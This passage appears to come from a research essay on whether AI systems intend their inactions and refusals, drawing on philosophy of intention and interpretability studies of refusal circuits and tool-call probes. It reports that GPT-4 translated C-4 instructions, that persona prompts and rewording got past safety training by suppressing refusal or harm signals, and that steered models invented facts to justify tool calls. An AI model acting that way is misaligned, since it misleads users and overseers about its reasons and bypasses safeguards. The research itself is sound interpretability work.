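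Ashton also lets an observer infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent had an alternative that was less likely to lead to it. Courts do something similar because they cannot observe a defendant's intentions directly. But taken literally, this rule would make the cost-saving agent's side effect a direct intention, because sending the message would have made a missed deadline less likely. The rule is useful as evidence of an aim, but it does not distinguish aims from side effects.

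Oblique intent also raises a problem when applied to things an agent does not do. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton supposes that the bomber could go shopping instead. Under the formal definition, the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange. An agent that foresees everything its choice rules out would obliquely intend not to do any of it. Bacchini's jogger, who omits to fly to New Delhi, is a similar case. Outside the law, researchers usually define intention more narrowly. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, starts from the view that agents do not intend every side effect they foresee.

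The law limits the problem to cases where the agent had a duty to act. Ashton generally requires an agent to act before it can intend a result, to separate intentions from daydreams. But Ashton notes that a person can commit murder by omission if they have a duty of care towards the victim. By analogy, the scheduling agent's silence would matter legally only if reminding clients was its job.

### What happened with GPT-4

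Nobody can simply look up the values that a language model assigns to outcomes, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this version agrees with the original for an agent that always maximises its expected value, however its environment changes, and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, an older model, came close enough to this ideal for the test to be useful, though they say it is unclear how well language models fit it.

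In one demonstration, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek emergency help. Of their examples, this one is the closest to inaction, since GPT-4 withheld the advice about aspirin until the user said that help was coming.

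They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first, then towards bananas once the user had said "monkey". On the behavioural test, it intended both the goal and the means.

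The last demonstration gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user said they already knew how.

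Both explanations point to a weakness that matters a great deal for inaction. The sentence that guarantees the outcome can also give the model new information or redirect its attention. Suppose the scheduling agent stayed silent because it had lost track of the client. An observer adds the sentence "This client will miss the deadline whatever you do", which reminds the agent of the client, and it sends a message to confirm the meeting. Under the test, its earlier silence would count as an attempt to make the client miss the deadline. If the agent still sent nothing after reading the sentence, it would look the same as the cost-saving agent, which had considered sending the message and decided against it.

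Knowing the agent's exact values would not solve this problem. The calculation compares silence with sending because the observer listed both as options, and it gives the same answer whether or not the agent ever compared them. Zimmerman's man on the porch might well prefer to stay in his chair. If he is too nervous to make up his mind, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition still counts his staying there as intended, as long as going to help remains on his list of options. They discuss a similar case, in which a climber is so upset by the thought of dropping his companion that he accidentally lets go of the rope, and they say that he had no alternative at that moment. That gives the right answer for the climber, but only because the person building the model removed the option. To find out whether an AI system considered acting at all, researchers need other evidence, such as signs in its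 activations that it represented the option.

### Do language models have intentions at all?

These definitions specify what an agent intends if it has something like beliefs and preferences. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have these, and whether having them would be enough for intention.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them best explains what it does. Their best argument is that such explanations increasingly work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's different outputs fit together as though they came from one underlying set of beliefs. Highly capable models were coherent enough for this description to predict their behaviour well. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes a related approach and describes them as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires",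 leaving open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is too easy to meet. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. One reply is that the standard does exclude some systems, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that talk of beliefs was not necessarily useful for early language models. But that study covered one-off decisions and beliefs, and intentions require more. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They are less sure that the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and they find the models' play in games suggestive but not decisive. Inaction is even harder for an interpretationist to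 assess, because a single silence gives an observer very little behaviour to explain.

The philosopher Michael Bratman sets a higher standard. He treats an intention as part of a plan, which settles a question so that the agent does not have to keep reconsidering it. The intention also rules out conflicting plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes this role as a screen for admitting new intentions. A person who has decided not to contact a client this week will not plan to call them on Wednesday. An agent that recalculates the value of a message every minute, and happens to get the same answer each time, has not settled anything. The outcome test does not distinguish between the two. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) argues that a language model may reason fluently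 without maintaining durable commitments. It may therefore lack what it needs to decide when to act and when to deliberately refrain.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) challenges the idea that intention requires planning. It discusses systems that learn from rewards which actions to take, without explicitly planning ahead. It relies on the legal theorist Antony Duff's account, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper concedes that calling what such a system learns a "belief" may stretch the word. But people also form intentions without much of a plan, like Clarke's walker who sees a snake and stops. Bratman's requirement seems too strong for refraining that lasts only a moment, but much more reasonable for not contacting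 a client for a week.

The intention must persist, but a language model may not have to supply that persistence itself. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a messaging system that stores planned messages and occasions for reconsidering them, including occasions to decide whether to resume contact after repeatedly deciding not to speak. A decision to stay silent could last in such a system even if the model retained nothing between calls. The intention would then belong to the model and its software together. Requiring persistence also does not make consciousness necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, takes most of its inspiration from Bratman but does not model states of mind.

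Some sceptics think the only intentions involved are those of the people who built the system. A Singapore court took this approach in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case that Ashton discusses. When an exchange lost its market data, a trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate, a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier. To decide whether the program's side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked to the programmer's state of mind, because the program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output). This approach is sensible for simple rules. If a developer writes a rule against sending messages after six o'clock, an agent that stays silent at seven is carrying out the developer's decision.

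Explaining a system's behaviour by its developers' intentions works less well for systems that learn. Ward and colleagues discuss two agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the aim is to collect a coin. The first trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. The second trained with coins in many different places and went for the coin wherever it was. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. The developers wanted both agents to get it, so their intentions cannot explain why the first ignored it.

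Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a more sweeping sceptical argument. They claim that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot have those intentions, even implicitly. They also report a reply from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who suggest that the intentions might be quite "lightweight", and who admit they have no clear argument that models can have them but see none that models can't. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly finds no decisive case against machine minds in general, and considers everyday talk a reasonable, though fallible, basis for ascribing undemanding states such as beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more doubtful, pointing out that even if a model's words are genuinely about things in the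 world, this does not show that the model does anything intentionally.

Other sceptics accept that an intention appears in the conversation but attribute it to a character the model is playing. Their best argument is that nothing inside the machine corresponds neatly to that character. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, a forum post, quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that ten underlying processes might together produce one user's "friend" while also generating millions of other characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that such characters are real. Unlike Frodo Baggins, they arise in live conversations, and the paper argues that they have their own intentions and that their earlier mental states cause later ones. The causal claim is the one that matters for inaction. If a scheduling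 character decides not to send a reminder, and the software never receives a command to send one because of that decision, then the decision causes the client to miss the deadline, whether we attribute the decision to the character or to the model.

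## Does a system that refuses represent the option it turns down?

Researchers have to look at a system's activations to find out whether it ever considered acting. They have mostly done so with refusals, which are easier to study than silent inaction because researchers can trace the first words of a refusal back through the model.

When an AI system declines a request, its activations might represent a reason against acting, the requested act as an option, or the declining itself. For the assistant tidying the shared folder, the reason would be that an auditor may need the customer records, the act would be deleting them, and the declining would be leaving them alone or telling the user that it won't delete them. A system can decline without representing a reason or an option, as a crude filter does when it blocks every instruction containing the word "delete". An assistant that knows about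 the audit and deletes the records anyway has represented both, but hasn't declined.

To refrain from something, a system must represent the option it turns down, which is the first item on the checklist. Experiments on refusal have found good evidence that models represent reasons for refusing and have signals that produce the refusal, but much less evidence that they represent the option they refuse. The best evidence that models represent options they turn down comes from research on how a model writes rhymes.

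### A default of not answering

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits, or groups of connected parts that together produce some behaviour, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features raised or lowered one another and the score of the next token. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they also changed the same features in Haiku itself and checked whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

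In one example, Haiku received a prompt to name, in one word, the sport played by Michael Batkin, a fictitious person. Its reply was an apology for finding no definitive record of him. The graph for the first word of the apology, "I", shows two competing pathways. Features related to sport raised the scores of sport names, while a group of "can't answer" features raised the score of "I" by much more.

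The "can't answer" features needed very little information about Batkin to turn on. They received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. They were strengthened by "unknown name" features, which also seem to turn on for any name unless something suppresses them.

When the question was about a familiar name, Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" group, whose activity fell to about a tenth of its level in the Batkin case, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by raising or suppressing one group of features at a time. The multipliers below are relative to a group's normal activity, and a negative multiplier pushes that activity below zero.

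| Question about | Change to Haiku | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", beginning an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" raised (+5×) | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed (−10×) | "Chess" (39%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" raised (+20×) | "I", beginning a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" suppressed (−20×) | Openings that led to words such as "Hypothetical" (91%) |
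| Jordan | "Unknown name" raised (+20×) | "Basketball" (99%) |

Except for the last row, the results fit the graph. They are good evidence that Haiku has an internal signal for declining, since raising or lowering it can produce or remove the refusal. They also show that Haiku was able to guess, which is what it had declined to do. Batkin has no sport to name, so any answer would be a guess, and with the default switched off Haiku answered chess.

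It is less clear that Haiku represented guessing as an option. "Chess" already had a probability of 0.01% before anyone intervened, but the model gives every token some probability. If that were enough, a model would represent every possible continuation as an option at every step. The sport features are better evidence, because they responded to the content of the question and pushed towards a certain kind of answer. But the graph shows only that the apology received more support. The researchers call the sport pathway "outvoted", but that can happen without any part of the model comparing a guess with an apology.

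A mistake by Haiku also casts doubt on how well the default responds to reasons. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer about him too. Haiku would have had a good reason to decline if it didn't confidently know any of Karpathy's papers, but the default apparently responded to whether the name was familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Haiku knows a person's papers.

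### A refusal that starts from a particular danger

Lindsey and colleagues found a different arrangement when they asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product separately but refuses to advertise the combination, which produces a toxic gas. In this graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the specific danger of mixing cleaning chemicals. These activated general "harmful request" features, which then activated features for refusing, followed by features for the word "I".

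The researchers suppressed three parts of this circuit, one at a time. Without the features for the chemical danger, Haiku wrote the advertisement but added a warning later. Without the "harmful request" features, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement, because the specific danger was still represented. Without the features marking the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it immediately warned the reader not to mix the two products. Features for warning the user had been present all along, but the assistant and refusal features had been inhibiting them.

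The same pattern seems to extend beyond cleaning products. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, respond mostly to ordinary text and feed into the general "harmful request" features, which respond mostly to conversations with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about kinds of harm while learning to predict text, and that later training connects them to refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) supports this with newer evidence. A probe could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in models before post-training. The post-trained versions produced a push towards refusal that was stronger and more specific to harmful prompts.

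This refusal is much closer than the Batkin apology to the case of the assistant that keeps the records for the auditor's sake. Haiku represented a reason against writing the advertisement, and the refusal depended on that reason. The evidence that Haiku also represented the option of writing it is weaker. The graph includes features for cleaning and for cleaning with ammonia, the advertisement's intended subject, but no identified feature represents writing the advertisement. The alternative that the circuit most clearly suppresses is the warning, which also wouldn't do what the user asked.

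### Two rhymes for one line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound, so it helps a model to represent alternative endings in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

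These features influenced what Haiku wrote. Given the line up to "starving", Haiku's last word was "rabbit" with a probability of 81% and "habit" with 19%. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the probability of "habit" rose to 95%. When they suppressed the features and let Haiku write more of the line, it also changed the words before the rhyme, describing his hunger as "a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

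This is the clearest case of a represented option that a model does not take. "Habit" was available to Haiku before the choice, in a form that could guide a whole line, and Haiku used it when the competing word was removed. Nothing suggests that Haiku formed a separate intention not to write "habit". If it intentionally left the word out, it did so only in the way that someone who takes the left path at Clarke's fork intentionally doesn't go right.

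Newer research suggests that Haiku is not the only model that plans this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) set out to compare this kind of planning across a wider range of language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) weakened the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those from another couplet. In larger open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the second line then ended with the new rhyme. Even a model that can plan may not always do so, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning, or the method may have missed the plan.

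A comparable finding for refusals would be that features for the opening of the bleach advertisement were active just before Haiku declined, and that strengthening them made Haiku write the advertisement. The bleach experiment didn't test this. It removed the reason for refusing, and Haiku then wrote the advertisement. This shows that Haiku could write it, but not that Haiku had a plan for writing it when it refused.

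### Recognising harm without refusing, and refusing without recognising harm

Earlier research made refusal look simpler, as if a single direction in a model's activations controlled it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed this "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises their finding that removing the direction from the activations stopped models refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But because the model refused the harmful requests and complied with the harmless ones, the direction could have represented the harm, the refusal, or a mixture.

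*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. Models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers removed the fixed markers that normally follow the user's message, which suggested that the refusal forms at those markers, after the model has read the whole request. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt, including the markers.

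They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with other refused requests at the second. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless.

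This grouping of activations might not affect anything, so Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction from the end of the request and steered models with it and with the refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so steering alone did not distinguish the two. They then used a task they called reply inversion, in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. It turns the request into a question about whether the request could cause harm. If the user wants to make a cake, for example, the model has to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

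When asked whether a request about a cake could cause harm, an unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". When the request is about making a bomb, the unsteered answer is "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues show in their slides that either reversing the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The result of adding the refusal direction is the most revealing, because if that direction represented a judgement that the request was dangerous, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

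The harmfulness and refusal directions were also nearly unrelated in the older model Llama 2, with a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same. In a later test on Llama 3.1, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the directions were similar in the middle layers and least similar in the late ones. (A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before.) Prompts that got round the model's safety training by giving it a persona to play left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. One method of rewording requests instead suppressed the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal in place, and the model still complied.

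Other recent studies found a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest at the ninth layer. The change that accompanies refusing was almost unrelated to that difference at every layer and kept growing into the late layers. This helps explain how the model could recognise harm about equally well in several languages but refuse unevenly across them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to tools still register harmfulness but turn it into refusal differently, and that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. An assistant that can delete files might therefore represent the harm of deleting customer records as well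 as a chatbot would but refuse less reliably.

If an assistant refuses a request that its activations place among the harmless ones, harm was probably not its reason, even if it tells the user otherwise. It could have had another reason, since these experiments looked only for harmfulness. If an assistant recognises harm but complies, it has represented a reason to refuse without the usual effect. A probe that finds this reason therefore can't establish that it explains a refusal.

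### Is declining one thing inside a model?

Later work has also complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal depends on cones, which are families of directions that can each produce refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found that refusal features in Haiku fell loosely into several groups. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the reasoning trace one model writes before it answers disrupts simple steering of refusal, which suggests that the refusal depends partly on text the model has already written.

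Different reasons for declining do seem to share some machinery. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied three kinds of request that a model should not simply answer:

- ambiguous questions, such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which version;
- questions about things that don't exist, such as who wrote an invented novel;
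- harmful instructions, such as a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

The researchers paired each request the model should decline with an answerable one from the same template, changing only the part that called for declining. For example, they paired a request for a lock-picking tutorial with one for a tutorial on planning a week's meals. They used 64 pairs of each of three kinds to compute one direction per kind in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adding a direction in the middle layers could make the model decline more answerable requests of that kind, and subtracting it could make the model decline fewer of the requests it should have declined. Steering with the direction from one kind also affected the other kinds.

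*C-ΔΘ* (2026) identified the parts of Llama-3.1-8B most responsible for refusing in each of five categories, including crime, hate and health. The selections for any two categories overlapped by 0.57 on average (the shared parts divided by all the parts in either selection), compared with about 0.11 expected for two random selections of the same size.

So a model may well represent declining as something distinct from the reasons for it, much as a person can say no for many reasons. But the reasons may share only something more superficial. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction might only be eliciting refusal words, and that it would be worth finding out whether models encode the concept of declining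 at all. The results from Itai and colleagues are slight evidence against the superficial reading, because they had another language model judge whether each response really declined instead of searching for stock phrases. But a shared signal could produce many different phrases without representing what they have in common.

None of these directions could represent the option turned down, because the researchers computed them by averaging over many requests. Averaging cancels out whatever is particular to each request, including what the user asked for. An average over requests about locks, novels and films may give a general signal for declining, but it can't represent picking a lock.

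### Answering and declining as rivals

In Haiku, declining to name Batkin's sport came from a default that a familiar name would have switched off. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the reverse in ten open models from five families. They took the score of the token that most strongly began an answer, *z*<sub>answer</sub>, and subtracted the score of the token that most strongly began an admission of not knowing, *z*<sub>abstain</sub>:

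Δ = *z*<sub>answer</sub> − *z*<sub>abstain</sub>

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ, measured before the model had written anything, matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

A model's final scores are approximately sums of contributions from its parts, so Nguyen and colleagues could work out which parts pushed Δ up, towards answering, and which pushed it down, towards declining. About 5% of the parts in a typical model accounted for the choice. The parts that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to correct the result. On one question with no definite answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of +3.25 and answered anyway. Across the ten models, Δ favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though the models had information that they were unanswerable.

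The contrast with Haiku may reflect differences between the models, their training or the questions, but it shows that not all language models decline by default. In these ten models, refusing to answer looks more like overcoming a tendency to act, which resembles Clarke's account of an intention that interferes with a process leading to action.

The comparison in Δ is still partly the researchers' own, because they divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an admission of ignorance and all other tokens, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's observer has to supply a list of alternatives. Any model will have a highest-scoring token in each group. Because the answering group contains almost every token, the early push towards answering may be only the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text. In that case, the model would tend to answer without representing answering as an option.

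### Can a default be a policy?

Haiku's default refusal looks very unlike turning down an option. The woman who passes up a chocolate considers taking one, and her intention not to explains why she doesn't. Haiku needs a special cause to answer a question, but not to decline one. Its "can't answer" features were on before anything about Batkin had an effect, and it apologized because nothing turned them off.

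But people also decline by default, and sometimes they do it intentionally. A press officer might say "no comment" to every reporter unless the topic is on a list cleared for discussion. She may give no thought to what she could say about a particular story, but she still intentionally doesn't comment on it, because she is following a policy. Haiku's structure is similar, in that declining is the default and recognising something familiar creates an exception. If the press officer misremembered the list and talked about the wrong merger, that wouldn't show that she had no policy, so Haiku's error about Karpathy isn't decisive either.

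The comparison with the press officer is weaker on whether the system represents the option it turns down. The press officer knows that she could comment, and she can consider it if a reporter gives her a good reason, so her policy is about commenting. The circuit study shows a rule-like pattern in Haiku, with sport features that may amount to a faint representation of guessing, but it doesn't show that the default is about guessing in this sense. One test would be to tell the model that a wild guess is welcome and would do no harm. If this weakened the "can't answer" features because the model now represented guessing as acceptable, the default would be behaving like a policy. If only familiar names could weaken them, it would be closer to a reflex.

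On present evidence, the bleach refusal is a better candidate for refraining than the Batkin apology, because the refusal depends on the system representing a reason that bears on that particular request.

### What these methods can miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The graphs also don't explain why a model attends to one part of a text rather than another. Not finding a feature for writing the bleach advertisement is therefore only weak evidence that Haiku had none.

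Strong interventions create a different problem because they show what a group of features can do when pushed hard. The group may have contributed much less to the original response, and unidentified parts of the model may have contributed the rest. The Batkin and Jordan experiments needed changes of five to twenty times normal activity to produce an effect, and raising the "unknown name" features broke Haiku without first making it decline to name Jordan's sport. Itai and colleagues also had to leave out the early layers, where steering often made the text degenerate.

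The findings may also not apply to the leading commercial models, because Haiku is two years old and most of the newer experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

Silent inaction is even harder to trace than a refusal. An attribution graph traces a token that the model produced back to its causes, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why a circuit failed to become active. If the assistant finishes the folder without mentioning the customer records, it has produced no refusal to trace. A researcher would have to look for a representation of a call to the deletion tool and strengthen it to see whether the deletion followed. The rhyme experiments did this successfully with a word, but here the researcher would first have to guess at which of forty or more steps the assistant might have had the deletion in mind.

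## What does a stated "I will not" show?

When a woman turns down a chocolate by saying "No, I won't have one", people normally accept that she is refraining. She can say what she intends without first watching what her hands do, and it would be strange for her to state the intention sincerely and not have it. Her statement is evidence of the intention because people who say they intend something usually do, though they sometimes lie or deceive themselves.

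A language model's training text is full of people avowing intentions and explaining their choices, so it could write such sentences fluently whatever its activations were doing. We therefore can't assume that they reflect its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own internal state as introspective. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, is right, but perhaps only because it learned the phrase in training. The state must also influence the description internally, so that the model isn't inferring the state from text it has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before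 or while describing it. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

Grounding matters most for "I will not". Suppose the assistant tidying the shared folder writes "I will not delete the customer records". This is good evidence of an intention only if the assistant would have written something else if it were going to delete them. The evidence also differs depending on whether the sentence appears in its reasoning trace, in its reply to the user, or in its answer to a question the next day.

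### Decisions a probe can read before the reasoning starts

A reasoning trace looks like a record of a decision being made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model has already decided when the trace begins. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with descriptions of the available tools. Some requests called for a tool, while others called for answering directly, asking for missing information or admitting that no tool would help. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a probe on them to predict whether the model would call a tool.

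The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score fell about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before any reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

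To find out whether this signal affected behaviour, the researchers steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using the difference between the average activations in cases with and without one. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, the results for 100 new cases in each direction were as follows:

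| Model | Set of requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so merely disturbing the activations was not enough.

The models often gave reasons for decisions that steering had forced on them. Without steering, Qwen3-4B declined a request to play the song "Baby Shark" because its only tool set the volume. When the researchers steered it towards a call, its reasoning mentioned the same limitation, but it still tried to play the song by setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed in each case. They agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards a call on the When2Call set, and in 53 of these they found that Qwen3-4B had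 invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

This kind of invention was much less common when steering made a model leave a tool unused. The judges agreed on 27 such flips for Qwen3-4B on the same set and found invented support in none of them. In 18, the main change was longer hesitation, and in seven the reasoning contained a smooth argument for not making the call. In one published example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model searched for one after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, its reasoning was nearly three times as long and included doubts about whether the city's name needed a state, and it told the user that the query was incomplete. A user could not have known that steering, rather than the missing state, had stopped the search.

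### What the probe may be reading

A probe can predict a decision without detecting one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes on six models and got similarly high scores, from 0.89 to 0.96. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, so the probes predicted whether the model needed a tool, not whether it would call one. The models' behaviour often did not match their need. On 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve alone, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. A model can therefore carry the information that a tool is unnecessary and still call it, just as it can detect harm in a request and still comply.

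The probe in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment might also have been detecting whether a tool was needed. If a model usually chooses well, it will usually make no call when no available tool fits the request. A probe that detects the lack of a suitable tool would then predict the outcome before the model had decided anything. In the same way, someone who sees heavy rain can predict that a walker will take an umbrella without knowing what the walker intends.

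Another possibility is that a probe detects the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that had several candidate answers. Using activations from just before a model's written reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time (chance was about 23%) and the second 22% (chance was about 19%). The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it. A probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens beforehand and 86% one token beforehand.

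Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, its final answer was easier to read than the option it was about to mention, even before it had mentioned any option. The model, task, probe and positions had all changed, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. Their causal tests were also inconclusive. In one, steering failed a preliminary check because it changed none of 400 answers. In the other, they swapped in activations from just before the model named a different candidate. This changed the next candidate it named in 70% of cases but almost never changed its final answer. They conclude that a readable answer does not by itself show when a model commits to it.

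This criticism applies only partly to the tool experiments. Just before the reasoning starts, a model is about to write an opening remark about the user's request, so the probe is unlikely to be detecting the words of a tool call. Steering also worked in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, but it could change the outcome by changing how the model represents the request. In the "Baby Shark" case, the model came to treat a volume control as a suitable tool for playing a song. The experiments establish that models have an early tendency to call or not call a tool and that this tendency influences what they do, but not that the tendency is already an intention.

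### Does an early decision make the reasoning irrelevant?

The reasoning is probably more than a commentary on a settled decision, because steering had much less effect when reasoning was switched off. On the When2Call set, the strongest steering suppressed 49% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls with reasoning and 18% without, and it induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Steering continued while the model wrote, so the reasoning probably carried part of the effect through to the final choice. The early and late predictions also disagreed in up to a fifth of cases. Some of these disagreements must be errors by the probe, but in others the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

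Sun and colleagues show more directly that a written sentence can affect whether a model acts. They wrote the beginning of the model's response for it, a technique called prefilling. When their probe predicted that a tool was unnecessary, they began the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, they began it with a sentence about needing one. The model then continued the response and could ignore the suggestion. Across six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, although the Llama models partly ignored the sentence. The sentence about solving the problem directly reads like a stated intention not to use a tool, and it helped cause the inaction even though the model had not written it.

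A model can also state an intention and fail to carry it out. When Sun and colleagues told the Llama models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool, the models said they intended to call one but never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Anyone who looked only at the missing calls might have thought that the models had decided not to use the tools.

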